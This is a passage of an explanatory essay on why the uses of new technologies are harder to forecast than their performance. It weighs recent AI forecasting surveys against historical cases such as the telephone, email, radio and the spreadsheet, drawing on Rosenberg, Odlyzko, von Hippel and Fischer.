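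The same people were much further off about money and public opinion. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year, but it was $30.4 billion. They thought 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did.

Participants could also give a range that they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer. These ranges contained the answer an average of 81 percent of the time on the five tests, but only 58 percent of the time on revenue. This suggests that forecasters were overconfident about adoption, although there was only one revenue question and revenue is at best a rough measure of adoption. The result is consistent with Wise's finding that effects are harder to predict than technical changes.

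Poor data probably contributed. Anyone can look up an AI system's latest test score, but the survey's starting figure for revenue was several months old in a fast-growing industry. Similarly, the expert panel saw an estimate that AI was already assisting with 2 percent of work hours, but a later version of the same research put the share between 1.6 and 6.6 percent. The panel's forecast of 18 percent by 2030 was therefore a ninefold increase from the estimate it saw, but could be less than a threefold increase from the actual share.

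Some of the panel's questions are about use, but nobody can score the forecasts yet. The median expert expects 15 percent of adults to use AI daily for companionship or emotional support by 2030, up from 6 percent in 2025. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from June and July 2026, experts and superforecasters both estimated that American chatbot users would want about $450, on average, to give up AI for a month, or $5,400 a year. In 2019 experiments, the figures were $8,414 a year for email and $17,530 for search engines, but the methods differed too much for an exact comparison.

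Questions about use are also hard to write. Murphy and colleagues had to drop one about how much of the school day would involve AI, because so many participants misunderstood it. A tournament can test only the uses its organizers think of. Even a perfectly run tournament based on the Canadian list of 1971, for example, would have had no question about email.

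## Why is the use of a technology harder to foresee than its performance?

Engineers decide which aspects of performance to improve and then spend years improving them, but customers decide what to do with the result. An engineer who predicts a faster machine is partly predicting the work of colleagues. *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (Rosenberg, 1996) cites surveys in which about 80 percent of research and development spending went into improving existing products. Advertisers try to steer customers toward particular uses, but they have much less control over use than engineers have over performance.

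This difference helps explain why Wise found technical changes easier to predict than their effects. It also helps explain why Albright's judges gave their highest ratings to forecasts about computing and communication, where performance had been improving steadily for years.

Customers' choices are hard to predict even when the product is simple. A new breakfast cereal, for example, involves little technical uncertainty, and its maker has usually asked people whether they like it. Yet Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, pointed out in a comment on Rosenberg's paper that 70 percent of new products that reach supermarket shelves disappear within 12 months.

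That still doesn't explain why forecasters repeatedly missed particular uses, such as friendly conversation. There are several explanations, and a case that supports one often counts against another.

### Crude machines and missing parts

Rosenberg argues that inventions are primitive when they first appear and that people judge them by what they see. A forecaster who expected little demand for a machine like ENIAC was therefore not far wrong, but failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become. Rosenberg's example is the elder Watson's undocumented dismissal of the computer market, but Sir Charles Darwin's statement of 1946 would support the argument just as well.

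Many uses also depend on a second invention, which a forecaster would have to foresee too. The patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never been important in communications. Lasers became valuable to telephone companies only when combined with glass fibers that could carry light over long distances, and the fibers of the early 1960s were too crude for that. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first fiber-optic one, installed in 1988, carried 40,000.

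Suppose that shopping from home requires an affordable terminal, a fast enough line, an electronic catalog, a safe way to pay and reliable delivery. If each has an 80 percent chance of being ready by a certain year, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five will be ready is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. A forecaster who predicts only that the terminal will be ready by then has an 80 percent chance of being right.

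In reality the chances are not independent. Cheap terminals, for example, give shops a reason to publish catalogs, which improves the odds. But forecasters seldom know the odds or how one affects another, so Rosenberg suggests that "ignorance" may describe their position better than "uncertainty".

Two habits of thought make the uses of a technology even harder to foresee. People imagine a new technology as an addition to the old system. In the 1830s they thought of railroads as feeders for canals, and in 1915 the chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company expected wireless telephones mainly to reach places where nobody could string a wire. Inventors also tend to start with one narrow problem. The steam engine began as a pump for flooded mines, and Aiken's computer began as a way to solve equations. Ceruzzi gives a similar explanation for the low estimates of the 1940s.

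Rosenberg's explanation fits the laser best, but email is evidence against it. Tomlinson could send mail across the ARPANET without waiting for another invention, because he combined two programs he already had and the recipients already had terminals.

The crudeness of a new technology makes its performance hard to foresee, as well as its use. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Crudeness alone can't explain why use is harder to foresee. A better explanation is that a new use usually needs more inventions at once than a single improvement in performance does.

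Rosenberg calls his evidence "anecdotal", and the economist Luc Soete, who also commented on the paper, suspected it was biased. Historians take an interest in technologies whose effects surprised people, so a collection of famous inventions will include too many of them. Soete also observed that chip research follows a fairly straightforward path, unlike research on new drugs. If so, people forecasting the future of computers had a reliable guide to their performance but not to their use.

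Mokyr added that inventions can face opposition. Angry neighbors burned down the workshop of Barthélemy Thimonnier, the French inventor of a sewing machine, and modern inventors have to think about regulators and lawsuits. The anger of local tailors doesn't change how fast a sewing machine sews, but it may determine whether anybody gets to use it.

### What an hour of computer time cost

People who ration an expensive machine learn to ask whether each use is worth the machine time. In 1953, a firm that used IBM's 701 for 40 hours a week paid about $70 to $104 in rent per hour of use, not counting staff.

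At the 1953 price, letting employees play games or exchange jokes on the computer would have wasted the firm's money. But a forecaster who assumed this would stay true would have ruled out many of the things people later did with computers. The MIT managers who thought personal mail would waste the time-sharing system's resources made the same kind of judgment.

People tend to use a technology more when additional use becomes cheaper. Andrew Odlyzko (2001), in *Content is Not King*, gives several examples. Americans sent more letters after Congress cut postal rates in the 1840s. In 1998 AT&T introduced a mobile telephone plan that included a fixed number of minutes, so additional calls within the allowance cost nothing. Other companies offered similar plans, and the average American subscriber's local calling rose from 130 minutes a month at the end of 1998 to 180 a year later. The telegraph,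 by contrast, was always too expensive and cumbersome to attract much casual conversation.

In Britain, the average use of a mobile phone fell from 4.8 to 4.2 minutes a day between the spring of 1999 and the spring of 2000. Odlyzko blames prepaid plans, which encourage people to limit their calls. But newer customers may have needed a mobile phone less than earlier customers did, so these figures don't isolate the effect of price.

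Scarcity explains the attitude of the MIT managers well, but it doesn't explain Gordon Moore's. Moore predicted the fall in the price of chips better than almost anyone and still couldn't see what a family would do with a computer. Scarcity also doesn't explain why home computers ended up in closets in the early 1980s, since some of them had cost less than $200. People need a reason to try a technology even when its price is low.

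Email spread through the ARPANET while computers were still expensive, but the researchers who used it did not pay for each message. The price users pay therefore seems to affect their behavior more than the machine's cost to its owner.

### Professional content and ordinary conversation

Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, argues that planners have for centuries overrated content, by which he means material that professionals prepare for large audiences, such as films, newspapers and recorded music. He thinks people value "connectivity", their ability to reach one another, much more highly.

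In 1832, newspapers made up as much as 95 percent of the weight of American mail but brought in no more than 15 percent of the revenue, and letters brought in most of the rest. A Budapest service that opened in 1893 sent subscribers news and entertainment over telephone lines for 18 forints a year, while ordinary telephone service cost 150. The British sent 159 million text messages in the second quarter of 1999 and 1.42 billion in the same quarter of 2000. Over roughly the same period, a new system for delivering content to mobile phones disappointed the companies that had promoted it.

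Planners may underestimate the value of messaging because a typical message, such as Odlyzko's example "How was your lunch?", looks worthless. A planner who compares one such message with one film will judge the film more valuable, without considering that people exchange billions of messages.

Public discussion of the early web had a similar emphasis. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book et al., 2002), a study from Elon University, sorted 244 predictions published between 1993 and 1995 in *The New York Times*, *Wired* and other popular publications. One of the nine main themes was that content would drive the internet's success. Many of the predictions concerned how people would sell information, or how information would change democracy, the economy and relations between countries, though others dealt with chat and community.

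Odlyzko's main evidence is a table of American revenue and spending in 1997, which includes these figures:

| Revenue or spending | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Telephone industry, all revenue | 256.1 |
| Motion picture industry, all revenue | 63.0 |
| Households' spending on telephone service | 85.4 |
| Households' spending on content | 133.5 |

The first two rows support Odlyzko, but the last two do not, because families spent 56 percent more on content than on the telephone. Odlyzko replies that much of the money spent on content goes to its makers, such as actors and writers, and contributes nothing to the network. That is a good answer for deciding how to finance a network, but less helpful for predicting what families will do with one. Only about a third of telephone revenue came from households, so the large total mainly reflects what businesses would pay.

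Radio is the clearest case against this explanation. According to Rosenberg, its inventor Guglielmo Marconi expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to use it for private messages. David Sarnoff, an immigrant from Russia with little education, imagined it bringing news and music into every home, and later led the company RCA as that happened. Marconi had overestimated the importance of conversation relative to content. Odlyzko points out that mobile phones earned more than radio broadcasting by 1997, but that was about 75 years after broadcasting began, so it does not make Marconi's forecast any better.

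Odlyzko's own forecasts were mixed. He expected people to use third-generation mobile networks, which were about to open, mainly for more voice calls, with content serving to attract callers. By about 2010, people were using smartphones on those networks for the web, maps, photographs and video. He also expected people to download films and music and play them later, but most internet traffic today is streaming video. He correctly predicted, however, that parents would film their children and send the clips to grandmothers. Such a clip is both content and part of a conversation, so it is hard to place on either side of his distinction.

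### Uses that did not exist yet

Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, has argued since the 1970s that users develop many of the innovations that manufacturers get credit for. In a 1976 study of 111 innovations in scientific instruments, he found that users had invented, built and first tested about 80 percent of those that other users considered a significant improvement. Typically, a scientist had a problem that the existing instrument could not solve, built something better and told colleagues about it. A manufacturer later began selling the improved version.

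In von Hippel's view, this happens because knowledge of a need is "sticky", meaning that it is hard to pass on. A scientist may not be able to explain exactly what is wrong with an instrument without working on it, so the manufacturer's engineers lack the knowledge that will lead to the new use. When the product is released, perhaps nobody has thought of that use, so a survey of experts or customers would not find it.

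Companies introduced beta blockers to treat two heart conditions, and doctors now use them for more than 20 conditions, largely because of discoveries made after the drugs went on sale, Rosenberg reports. The spreadsheet is a similar example from computing. Dan Bricklin thought of it in 1978 as a student at Harvard Business School, where changing one number in a business plan meant recalculating many others by hand. VisiCalc, the program he wrote with Bob Frankston, went on sale in 1979 and gave many offices a reason to buy an Apple II, which Apple had not designed for this use.

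Scientists and programmers are unusually well equipped to invent things, so von Hippel's 80 percent figure can't be applied to families. People also described many home uses long before anyone could try them, as McCarthy's 1970 paper shows.

People generally use new technologies to do what they have always wanted to do, such as keeping in touch, according to an essay quoted in LIRNEasia's *ICTs and loneliness* (2012). Companies marketed the telephone and the automobile for other purposes, but Americans, especially women, turned both into "technologies of sociability". Books and television developed differently, by the essay's own account. Von Hippel's explanation suits the spreadsheet better than it suits email or Minitel's chat services, because people already wanted to talk to each other.

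### What company heads say in public

A company head who talks about the future is also talking to customers, investors and competitors. *Forecasting Market Demand for New Telecommunications Services* (McBurney, Parsons and Green, 2000), which draws on experience in the industry, reports that marketing teams at new telecommunications companies usually have to produce forecasts for many groups with different needs. A bank deciding on a loan and a manager deciding how many staff to hire may get different forecasts.

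Few records show both what a forecaster said and what the forecaster believed. Ed Roberts of MITS is a small exception, since he gave his bankers a much higher sales forecast for the Altair than he believed.

A May 2000 speech by Edgar Bronfman Jr., whose company Seagram owned a major record business, best fits this explanation. He said that without content the internet would be "a valueless collection of silent machines with gray screens". People were by then sharing music files through Napster without paying for them. Odlyzko notes that Bronfman was facing the possible collapse of his business model and wanted the internet designed to protect it.

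Commercial interest could distort both kinds of forecast, but it probably distorts forecasts of use more. A buyer can check a machine's speed on the day it arrives, so exaggerating it is much riskier than exaggerating how families will live in 20 years.

Faked forecasts can't be the whole explanation, because companies also acted on bad forecasts that they had no reason to fake. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, turned down a chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000 in 1876. The article gives no source for Orton's supposed remark about an "electrical toy". But if the refusal took place, as Rosenberg also reports, Orton's doubts were probably sincere, since someone who only pretended to doubt the telephone would have bought the patents. Western Union was handling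 nearly 20 million telegrams a year, more than four times as many as a decade earlier, so he had good reason to believe in the telegraph.

### The telephone companies and gossip

The early telephone industry is a useful comparison because its managers could see how people used the telephone and still disapproved of that use for decades. The sociologist Claude Fischer studied the industry's advertising in the United States. In *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité* (1990), he concludes that promoters regarded the telephone as a descendant of the telegraph and assumed that people would use it in the same way. They did not intend it for gossip, but customers gossiped anyway, and Fischer credits them, not the industry, with making the telephone sociable.

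Telephone companies advertised their service as a way to get news, order groceries and send urgent messages, according to the University of Houston, and complained about frivolous calls. They did not begin to promote friendly conversation until the 1920s, more than 40 years after Bell invented the telephone.

Rosenberg describes a habit of assuming that a new technology will do the old one's job, and this fits the telephone well. The telephone's early crudeness does not explain why companies discouraged gossip, because it was good enough for gossip long before they approved of such calls. Odlyzko's explanation fits only partly. Some early promoters imagined the telephone as a way to deliver content, and Bell impressed the judges at an exhibition in Philadelphia in June 1876 with a recitation of Hamlet's soliloquy. But the companies that discouraged gossip knew that customers wanted to talk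 to one another, even though they were wrong about which conversations mattered.

Flat monthly rates probably strengthened the companies' disapproval, because a long chat kept a line busy without bringing in extra money. Odlyzko notes that a report for the city of Chicago in the 1900s recommended charging by use to reduce "useless calls".

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, gave the telephone's forecasters more credit. In 1983 he published a comparison of early predictions about the telephone with what happened. Book and colleagues report that he found the best forecasters considered the technology and the market together, but few forecasts included any market analysis.

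In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell wrote from London to the organizers of a new telephone company, describing homes, shops and factories connected through a central office, with lines eventually joining the offices of different cities. His forecast was excellent, though he was also describing a business that he and his associates could help build. The predictions that the telephone would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not from telephone engineers or experts on policing.

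Pool's and Fischer's findings are compatible. An entrepreneur who works out who will pay for a telephone can predict the network's customers and shape quite well without knowing what those customers will talk about once they are connected.

Predictions of the telephone's wider effects are hard to judge even now. Pool, quoted in American Heritage, wrote that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". Graham Rayman lists predictions that the telephone would erase regional accents, end letter writing, reduce traffic jams or create a "kinship of humanity". Fischer concluded in a 1992 book that nobody could prove that any of these things had happened, and that Americans had used the telephone "to more vigorously pursue their characteristic ways of life".

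A technology's social effects are harder to verify than its performance. Engineers can count the calls a cable carries, but nobody can observe how accents would have changed in the 20th century without telephones. A scorer who demands proof will therefore mark many forecasts of effects as failures, which may explain some of the gap that Wise found.

Elon University notes that predictions about the telephone closely resemble later ones about the internet. People expected both to strengthen democracy and to let workers leave the cities. Because the two technologies are so different, the similar predictions may reflect what forecasters hope for from any new way to communicate.

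### Were the experts ever asked?

Perhaps experts can foresee use well enough, but people usually ask them about machines. Christopher Evans, for example, asked the pioneers he interviewed about machines. The 1982 videotex study, however, had to describe life at home. The Pew Research Center considers its list of uses fairly accurate, although the study predicted the wrong technology.

Editors also affect which forecasts survive by choosing whose to publish. Book and colleagues cite a study in which high school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to anticipate a technology's success, and point out that newspapers and magazines do not give these students a platform. The published record may therefore omit good forecasts of how technology would be used, made by people nobody asked, including engineers with no public role.

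This objection explains why many experts said nothing about use, but not why so many who did discuss it were wrong. Baran's respondents and IBM's panelists were considering services for the home but still underrated personal mail. Telephone companies were already complaining about gossip without an interviewer raising the subject.
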